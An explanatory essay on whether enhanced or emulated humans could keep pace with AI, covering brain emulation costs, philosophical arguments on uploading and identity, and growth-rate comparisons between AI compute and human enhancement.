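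In an experiment on worms, researchers stimulated individual neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because the worm's neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside the synapses.

### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The table is based mainly on the figures of Zanichelli and colleagues.

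| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in several individuals | About half | 136 neurons that steer a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too | Parts of the brain, cell by cell | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | 52,000 detailed neurons of the visual cortex and 179,000 simpler ones |
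| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Networks approaching human scale, with simplified neurons and no real wiring map |

Biologists published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. The virtual worm in the table, BAAIWorm, moves in a realistic zigzag and follows a chemical trail, but it covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only this kind of movement. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. By the team's scaling estimate, predicting nine times as many steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, still proposes the worm for "a first actual attempt".

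Pooling data from hundreds of worms also produces a model that does not match any individual worm, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Such a model may be acceptable to a biologist, but a person who hopes to be uploaded needs a model of their own brain.

The most striking demonstrations have come from flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of a female fly's brain into a working model by giving every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant for the whole brain. They chose the constant so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. This is impressive for such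 a simple model, and it suggests that much of a fly's behaviour comes from its wiring. But the model has no spontaneous activity or learning, and it leaves out most chemical signalling.

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In its video, a virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, according to Троицкий вариант's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). The brain model came from Shiu's work. The new part was the link between brain and body, and Eon had not released its code when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Without that code, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model and how much from the engineering around it.

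A newer map may make such links easier to build. It covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries commands to the body. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) puts the count at about 166,700 neurons. Hobbyists soon had fly connectomes playing video games. Mineault, who writes that "we have not uploaded flies", examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run from the senses through the brain to movement. For instance, the fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber has learned one track and makes little use of what it sees.

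The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. By January 2025 people had checked the wiring of about 1,700 of them. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the expected cost of a map has fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for human checking, and take up to 17 years. The newer estimate is $100 million and about five years, using tissue that swells to twenty times its size, coloured protein labels for individual neurons and AI that corrects the tracing.

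A human connectome would cost about $120 billion at the newer price per neuron, or about $300 billion at the same project's price per cubic millimetre. AI companies already make spending commitments of that order. The largest human sample so far is a cubic millimetre with about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

Money would not solve the problem of recording a living human brain. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't follow single neurons more than a millimetre or two below the surface. Even in a mouse, it is currently impossible to know what every neuron is doing, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that emulating a mouse or a person will depend on predicting how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would have to learn to make these predictions in small animals,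 where they can check them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the project, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### The overhead of copying a brain

Hardware would matter more once the data existed, and the amount needed depends on how detailed the emulation has to be. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the hardware requirements in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. The table gives their figures for running one human brain in real time, and the last column shows the peak rate of Colossus 2 divided by each figure.

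| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Brains on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 million |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2,900 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 0.29 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 0.0003 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 0.00003 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3×10⁻²² |

Most people at the workshop behind the whole brain emulation roadmap expected that emulating a human brain in real time would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations per second, and Sotala quotes the same range. If it is enough to simulate when each neuron fires, the world's largest AI data centre could emulate the population of a small town. If the emulation has to follow the electrical state of every branch of every neuron, the same site would need three and a half days to emulate one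 person for a day.

Suppose that firing is enough, so that an emulation costs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that an AI of equal ability needs 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's middle estimate for matching a brain. The number of copies that fit on the same hardware differs by a factor of

10¹⁸ / 10¹⁵ = 1,000.

A rack of 72 Rubin chips could run one emulation or 1,260 AIs. At the energy use and electricity price worked out earlier, an hour of thinking would cost about $14 for the emulation and less than 2 cents for each AI. The emulation costs more because it copies the brain's methods. When a person adds 347 and 585, billions of neurons are active, and the emulation has to calculate what all of them do, while an AI can add the two numbers directly.

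Memory could be an even tighter limit. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for each neuron of a mouse. At the same rate, emulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take at most 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which 20 Rubin chips can supply at peak speed. But the emulation would also need 1,300 to 2,600 TB of memory, enough to fill 4,500 to 9,000 of those chips. NVIDIA's 40,000-chip site could therefore hold between four and nine people. By the earlier estimate, the same site could hold 600,000 instances of a trillion-weight AI, because the instances share one set of weights. Emulations couldn't share memory as easily, because experience would change the synapses of each copy differently.

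The spare arithmetic could make those few emulations run faster than real time if the memory and the connections between chips were fast enough. At a thousand times normal speed, a year of thinking would take less than nine hours. Slower memory would hold more people for less money, but each would probably think more slowly.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that an emulation with enough speed and memory could think anything an AI could. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can run the programs of any other. He considers human brains universal in this sense, so they can think whatever an artificial general intelligence can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise.

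In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch argues that if an AI had special hardware for ideas that people lack, a device could make up for the difference. He imagines somebody born without a part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out the same signals would do the same job.

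Deutsch also makes a claim about software, that people are "universal explainers" who can in principle create and understand an explanation of anything that has one. On this view, differences between people come from what they have learned and what they want to learn, except in cases of brain damage. He didn't extend this to the AI of 2019, which he thought could only pursue goals that its designers had fixed. His argument implies that people can in principle understand as much as any future machine that can create explanations, and more than any that can't.

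Patel doubts that anyone can easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain, and for a living brain this objection is strong. Deutsch says people can use any faster computer to make their own thinking just as fast, but a person connected to one still makes decisions at about 10 bits a second. Deutsch's argument is much stronger for an emulation, which would speed up with its hardware. Even then, extra memory is harder to add than extra speed. An engineer can attach another drive to the computer in a minute, but an emulated person would have to learn to use new neurons, and nobody knows how to add them so that she could hold fifty items in mind instead of five.

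Being able to solve a problem is also very different from solving it in time. Gemma 4 31B does about 62 billion operations for each token. A person with enough paper could do the same operations by hand, but at one every ten seconds, without sleep, the first token would take almost 20,000 years. Deutsch accepts this. He says that people couldn't solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe.

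Critics think Deutsch concedes too little. morningstar-daemon's *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) points out that two computers can both be universal while one is far more capable. A comment in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* adds that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. Every finite mind has a limit on the theories it can hold, so a mind with more memory may be able to hold theories that another cannot.

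### Can one mind be better in kind?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats quality of intelligence as an advantage separate from speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, explains that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it were no faster than they are. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee that lived for a thousand years would presumably still not learn algebra, so it must lack something besides time.

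Deutsch would agree about the chimpanzee but explain it differently. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, since people don't use all of their memory anyway. Installing that mind would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons, and the result would be a person in an inadequate brain. On this account, there is only one threshold, which people have crossed and apes haven't. But the ape could think human thoughts "in principle" only by becoming somebody else. If there were a second threshold above people, people might also have to become somebody else to cross it.

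Nobody has found such a threshold, and it would be hard for minds below it to recognise. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. If each of its 17 million lines has ten words, a person reading for eight hours a day would need four years to read it. An emulation running a thousand times faster would need less than 12 hours. This is only a difference in speed, as Deutsch would expect. The test of quality would be whether the emulated reader then saw why the theorem is true or could only confirm that each line follows from the ones before.

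Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach partly reconciles the two views. Direct reach is what a mind can do as it is, and indirect reach includes what it could do after building a better mind. He thinks fast minds, large groups of minds and minds of higher quality could each eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Deutsch's universality is close to a claim about indirect reach, and it may well be true. But a competitor who needs an answer this year depends on direct reach, where quality could matter a great deal. An emulation that began as a faithful copy of a human mind would start with that mind's direct reach, multiplied by the emulation's speed.

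### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers thinks a person who moves their mind onto a computer is most likely to survive if the transfer is gradual. A tiny machine attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce the neuron's behaviour and replaces it, then moves on to the next, until a computer does all the processing.

Chalmers argues that the person would stay conscious because the alternatives are implausible. If the finished upload had no experiences, the person's experiences must have either stopped suddenly when one neuron was replaced, or faded while the person kept behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both very hard to believe. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does. It is also less convincing to people who think that consciousness depends on biology. They can reply that a machine that copies all of someone's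 behaviour would say it felt fine even if it had no experiences.

A conscious upload is not necessarily the person who was scanned, since an identical twin is also conscious but is a different person. Chalmers imagines that somebody scans Dave without harming him and runs the result on a computer. This leaves BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who is in the computer. Most people would say BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave during the scan would turn the copy into Dave.

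In the opposite argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with digital parts each month for 100 months. Few people would say he dies in any particular month, so the fully digital Dave at the end should still be Dave. The surgeons could then do the same in hours, or in seconds, and at some point this becomes hard to distinguish from replacing the whole brain at once.

These arguments contradict each other. Optimists can reply that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. Pessimists can reply that the intermediate stages are essential, just as everyone agrees that a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one at a time. Some even more pessimistic philosophers argue that slow replacement raises the same problems as fast replacement, so if the fast method kills the person, the slow one does too.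 Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual method but is unsure about the instant one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive teletransportation, which destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, while 31% thought the person would die. Among those who tie identity to memories and other psychological links, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who tie it to the living organism.

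The case that Dave would survive gradual replacement is strongest when each new part behaves exactly like the old one, but exact replacements would not make him think faster, so they would not help him keep up with AI. Even with 99% of his brain replaced, the artificial parts would have to wait for the remaining neurons, and most of the gain in speed would come only after the last of those had gone. Improving his memory or reasoning would then make him less like the original. Chalmers thinks a person could survive that as well, if each change were small and left enough psychological continuity with the stage before.

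### Who has caught up?

Suppose the digital Dave eventually matches the best AI. People who think a person is a living organism will say that Dave is dead and that one machine has caught up with another, while people who think memories and character are enough for him to survive will say that Dave has caught up. Others might agree that he survived but deny that he is still human, just as a caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly but is no longer a caterpillar. On any of these views, he is no longer an enhanced human mind in the sense used here.

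The overhead would put pressure on him to change further. If his emulation costs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and an equally able AI costs 10¹⁵, engineers could narrow the gap by replacing parts of him with code as efficient as the AI's. With a share *s* of the original emulation left, he would cost

*s* × 10¹⁸ + (1 − *s*) × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Replacing 90% of Dave would still leave him about 100 times as expensive to run as the AI. Getting within a factor of two would require replacing 99.9% of him. Dave might not mind if those parts only did arithmetic or recognised faces. But eventually his judgment and sense of humour would have to be replaced too, and he would have to decide how much of himself he was willing to give up to be cheaper to run.

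If the scan leaves the original unharmed, BioDave is as slow and forgetful as he was before it. His digital copy, DigiDave, may do a year's work in less than a day. BioDave could say he had caught up with AI only if he counted someone else's success as his own.

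## How fast each side's resources grow

A person who keeps a living brain starts with far fewer computing resources than a large data centre, but could catch up if those resources grew at a higher rate, just as a small savings account with a higher interest rate eventually overtakes a large one. The time this would take can be calculated from the starting amounts and the two growth rates, although the rates are harder to find for minds than for savings accounts.

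### When a gap closes

Suppose an AI starts with *R* times the resources of an enhanced human. If the AI's resources grow at a continuous rate *a* and the human's at *h*, the logarithm of the gap after *t* years is

ln(*R*) + (*a* − *h*) × *t*.

The human has caught up when the gap is 1 and its logarithm is therefore 0, which happens after

*t* = ln(*R*) / (*h* − *a*) years.

This works only if *h* is greater than *a*. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm (ln) of the yearly growth factor. Resources that grow 2.5 times a year have a rate of 0.92, and resources that double every two years have a rate of 0.35. If the rates change, their averages over the whole period can replace them.

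We use 2.9 million for *R*, which is how many brains' worth of computation Colossus 2 has on Carlsmith's middle estimate. We also assume that the person's resources double every two years, far faster than any enhancement has achieved.

| Case | AI's growth | Gap after ten years | Time until it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps growing faster | 2.5 times a year | 860 million | Never |
| Both grow equally | Doubles every two years | 2.9 million | Never |
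| AI stops growing | None | 91,000 | 43 years |

If both sides' resources grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same but the absolute difference increases. After ten years, the person would have the computing power of 32 brains and the AI would have the computing power of 93 million.

The 43-year figure in the last row depends little on how much computation a brain does, and much more on small differences between the growth rates. Carlsmith's low estimate gives 56 years and his high one gives 30, because a hundredfold change in the starting gap adds or removes only about 13 years.

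### What drives AI's growth

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three parts. Yearly factors multiply, while continuous rates simply add up.

| Component | Growth per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (compute per dollar) | 1.5 times | 0.41 |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 times | 0.92 |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 1.10 |
| All three | 11.25 times | 2.42 |

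One estimate, rounded down, is that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, it would grow 10 billion times in a decade, so for each instance a company can run today, it could then run more instances than there are people.

Newer data partly confirm these figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with the 3.75 obtained by multiplying the first two rows of the table. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI is 90% confident that this factor is between 4 and 6.

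Training can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. At these rates, the largest training run's share of new chips doubles every year, so a run that takes 5% of them now would need all of them in a little over four years. Developers can delay this by running the chips for longer or using them more efficiently. Efficiency seems to be improving for running AI agents day to day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' total arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

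Estimates of algorithmic progress agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an Epoch AI estimate equivalent to 2.8 times a year, an estimate of 3 times from a study of prices, and a guess of 4 times by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of 6 times. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for chip sales by algorithmic gains of 3 to 6 times gives total growth of 7.5 to 15 times a year, so ten is a reasonable round number.

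Better hardware and algorithms also help a person who rents computing. On a fixed budget, that person gets about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year, though all of this growth is outside the person's brain. An AI company gets 11.25 times as much only because it also increases its spending.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The rate *a* may itself be rising, because AI now helps to develop AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. It judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

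The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

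Simply doubling *a* in the formula would be a mistake. Doubling a continuous rate squares the yearly factor, so 11.25 would become 127. If hardware and investment kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve 34-fold a year instead of threefold. That seems too much. A more likely explanation is that developers have become especially good at training models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. METR warns that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has a similar caveat about the acceleration it found around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

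Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said publishing the causes could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

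Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from a few weeks earlier, found no significant acceleration, which seems to contradict this. The company had questioned 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index built from 92 tests, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more money and computing power.

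The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. The 30% speed-up in Google's index may be chance, but it matches the low end of METR's range. The companies may also differ in how much their researchers use AI and in which unreleased models they include. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7 until METR added models the company had not yet released.

What happens next depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors with little or no human help. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* quotes Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, as saying his industry was "pretty far from the end state" of that process. Earlier, in August, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI had both predicted it would arrive in 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*.

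If they are right, *a* would not stay constant. Suppose the first tenfold increase in effective compute takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, effective compute would become infinite within two years. This is hyperbolic growth, which no physical process can sustain. Genewein and colleagues expect such a curve to bend into an S-shape well before that point, but they don't know when.

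### What could slow it down

Investment is the component most likely to slow. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. If that spending grew 2.5-fold each year, Alphabet alone would spend $8 trillion in 2030 and, in 2033, about as much as the whole world economy now produces in a year. Investors may lose patience long before then. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted in August that revenue from AI could not yet support the industry's spending, according to 鲍.

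Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without growing investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Chips are already scarce, but supply is growing quickly. Pichai said that Google's present computing power reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry wishes they had planned for twice as much. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The shortage therefore prevents sudden jumps more than it prevents growth. Pichai also thinks some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms. If he is right, the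 chip shortage may slightly speed up algorithmic progress.

Electricity is a more distant limit for the world as a whole, though it can delay a particular site for years. At Colossus 2's power use per unit of compute, the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 17 gigawatts. The world generates around 3,500 gigawatts on average. If AI compute keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year and new chips raise compute per watt by a factor of 1.5 each year, then in a little over ten years AI would need as much electricity as the world generates today. Google is looking into data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful, but Pichai expects the project to take decades to pay off, if it ever does.

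Developers may also run short of good data. Some researchers expect the supply of fresh human writing to run out within this decade. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse. Filtering that output helps, but mainly in fields such as Go, where a computer can check the answers.

Growth may also slow because research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a company whose effective compute grew tenfold a year could run 18 times as many systems after 15 months, at little extra cost. The systems would still have to wait for their experiments and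 for factories to make the next chips.

METR saw no sign that a lack of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times during the study.

Even if investment levelled off and algorithms stopped improving, AI hardware that gets 1.5 times better each year would double in performance in under 21 months. A person whose resources doubled every two years would continue to fall behind.

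### Better genes, twenty years later

Nobody publishes a growth rate for human minds, so any value of *h* has to come from what particular enhancements can do. Embryo selection has attracted the most attention. A fertility clinic takes a few cells from each of a couple's embryos, reads their DNA and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a score. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over choosing at random is roughly

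*i* × 7.5 × ρ IQ points.

Here *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group usually exceeds the group's average, and ρ is the correlation between the score and the embryos' true genetic differences. The 7.5 points are the standard deviation in genetic potential among embryos with the same parents, if the additive effects of genes account for half the variation in IQ.

| Embryos | Perfect score (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
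|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 points | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 9.4 | 3.8 |

In 2019 the geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 The Guardian reported that the company Heliospect was advertising a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. These figures roughly match the last two columns of the table.

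Much of the dispute is about ρ. A score may predict well across a whole population partly because genes correlate with wealth and schooling. Embryos of the same parents would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them. Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. A variant that helps with test results may also raise the risk of a disease. Most couples have only a few usable embryos. Getting a hundred would be much easier if laboratories could make eggs from ordinary cells, which researchers have done in mice but not yet in people.

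Editing embryos could add variants that neither parent has, but each variant typically has a tiny effect. Fifty edits worth 0.2 IQ points each would add ten points, provided that scientists had identified the right variants and that their effects added up. Every edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos. He had tried to change only one gene, to protect them against HIV, and a court sent him to prison the following year.

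Even if everything worked, a child conceived in December 2026 would not turn 20 until 2047. If AI compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would be 90 million times larger by then. That pace almost certainly won't last, but hardware improvement alone, at a factor of 1.5 a year, would multiply compute by 3,300.

IQ points are also hard to convert into resources. An IQ score ranks a person among others, and someone with a score of 110 doesn't have 10% more memory or processing than someone with 100. If resources doubled with every selected generation, which is a generous assumption, and generations were 25 years apart, *h* would be about 0.03. The AI's rate for raw compute is 30 times as high.

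### Drugs, schooling and implants

Drugs work within hours, but their effects are small and soon wear off. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found an average improvement of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate (Ritalin). On an IQ scale that would be two or three points. Raising the dose doesn't keep increasing the benefit, so drugs provide a one-time gain rather than continuing growth.

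People who practise memory games get better at those games but rarely improve at other tasks. School does more to raise general ability, and Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that each additional year of education raised IQ by about one to five points. But each gain takes a year, and most people in rich countries already get many years of schooling.

Implants are the only route whose growth rate is fairly easy to calculate. Neuralink's best cursor result rose by 19% in 27 months, or about 8% a year. Gemma 4 31B writes nearly 13,000 bits a second, about 1,100 times the implant record. By the catch-up formula, a person would need about 90 years to match it, even if no AI ever wrote faster than Gemma does now. Two results from two participants are weak evidence for a forecast, but the hardware has also improved slowly. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found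 in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

Brain mapping is getting cheaper much faster than that, but it does more for emulation than for living brains.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares think human enhancement will come too late to compete with AI. In "Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. They accept that engineers could do this in principle, but nobody with the technology of 1908 could have built a horse to compete with Ford's Model T, even with a head start of two to twenty years. Cars will have been on the roads for a long time before anyone can build such a horse.

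Enhancement research meant to raise *h* might also raise *a*, because it could help AI researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge could give AI researchers ideas before biologists could use it to build a useful implant. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, sees the same problem with emulation, since learning how parts of the cortex compute could lead to a brain-inspired AI before anyone had emulated a person.

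Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, also gives a figure for how long people could hold on. Once AI matches people across the board and is rapidly improving itself, he thinks the available enhancements would let them keep up for no more than "a few weeks or months". He doesn't show a calculation, but the growth rates lead to a similar answer. An enhancement that multiplies a person's resources by *M*, once, makes up for

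ln(*M*) / *a* years

of AI growth. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a 10% improvement lasts 15 days and a doubling lasts three and a half months. Even a tenfold improvement would last only a year. These times apply to someone who starts level with the AI, and anyone already behind would just reach the same shortfall a little later.

The argument is strong as a forecast of what will happen if AI development continues at close to its present speed. The comparison with horses fails in one respect, because people can influence whether AI is built, as horses could not with Ford's cars.

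### Worth having anyway

People would have the best chance of catching up if AI growth slowed while enhancement sped up, and AI could help speed up enhancement. It already corrects the tracing of neurons in brain maps, and it may find better drugs or more reliable genetic scores. But faster discovery doesn't shorten a pregnancy or a childhood, and doctors would still need years to learn whether an implant is safe. Shulman expects advanced AI to develop emulation quickly. People would then get the technology from an AI that was already ahead of them, if its owners or the AI itself chose to provide it.

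Enhancement can also be worthwhile even if people never catch up with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to keep up "doomed", but they still want people to pursue enhancement, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger they see in superintelligence. Shulman thinks the benefit would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as making the first human-level systems safe. He also mentions implants that might show whether American and Chinese leaders were telling the truth about an AI treaty.

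Small gains in average IQ could matter. Among 100,000 people with ordinary IQ scores, about 135 score above 145. If embryo selection raised the group's average by five points and left the spread unchanged, about 380 would score that high. That could nearly triple the number of people able to do the most difficult research, although they would need to be adults before the important decisions were made.

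Most people who want a better memory aren't trying to beat a data centre. A student who remembers more of what she reads benefits from it, however much a computer can store.

### Choosing a lower rate

The growth of AI depends on what companies decide to build and what governments allow, so *a* is partly a choice. On 12 September 2026, while METR was still at work in his company, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary worldwide slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

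The leading companies have since signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* describes it as a pledge of stronger internal controls and monitoring, which by itself does not limit growth. Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill in September to ban self-improving AI. OpenAI asked the United States to lead the development of global standards for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt all AI research and development.

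A ban on self-improvement would mainly slow progress in algorithms, and companies could keep buying chips. A cap on data centres would slow investment, but programmers could still get more out of existing machines. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible brakes, and note that competition between companies and between countries may override it.

The later AI compute stops growing, the longer people will need to catch up. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 in the year before a halt, a person whose resources double every two years needs another 2.6 years to close the gap. If a country cheated by secretly expanding its computing by 10% a year after the halt, the 43 years in the earlier example would become 59.

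A halt would also have to be long. Two decades would give one generation of selected children time to grow up, but two years might only be enough for one more implant trial. If people doubled their resources every two years, a ten-year pause would reduce the gap from 2.9 million-fold to 91,000-fold. Once AI compute began growing 2.5 times a year again, the gap would return to its original size in about six years.

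## What extra resources buy, and where they stop helping

A 2.9-million-fold lead in computing power helps more with some tasks than others. If people keep falling further behind in computing power, the gap in ability may widen, stay the same or even close.

### Three curves

Suppose an AI and an enhanced human both keep gaining compute, and the AI always has 1,000 times as much. The table gives their scores under three rules. In the first, the score equals the compute *C*. In the second, it is 10 × log₁₀ *C*, so every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. In the third, it is 100 × *C* / (*C* + 10), which is always below 100.

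| Person's compute | Proportional (person, AI) | Logarithmic (person, AI) | With a ceiling (person, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1,000 | 0, 30 | 9.1, 99.0 |
| 10 | 10, 10,000 | 10, 40 | 50.0, 99.9 |
| 100 | 100, 100,000 | 20, 50 | 90.9, 99.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000,000 | 30, 60 | 99.0, 99.999 |

Doubling the computing resources roughly doubles the output when a job consists of many separate pieces, such as trying passwords. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are another example. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, one model tried about 4,000 open problems and used an average of three hours' compute for each solution it found. With twice the compute, it could have tried twice as many problems and would probably have solved about twice as many, as long as the new ones were no harder.

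Under the logarithmic rule, the AI stays exactly 30 points ahead however much both sides grow, but with a ceiling, its lead shrinks from 90 points to 1.

Sometimes scores stop rising because a test is too easy to measure further gains in ability. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes four leading models that each got a perfect score on 52 standard engineering problems. A model with 1,000 times their compute could not have scored higher. But on 25 harder problems, the scores of 14 models ranged from 0 to 25.

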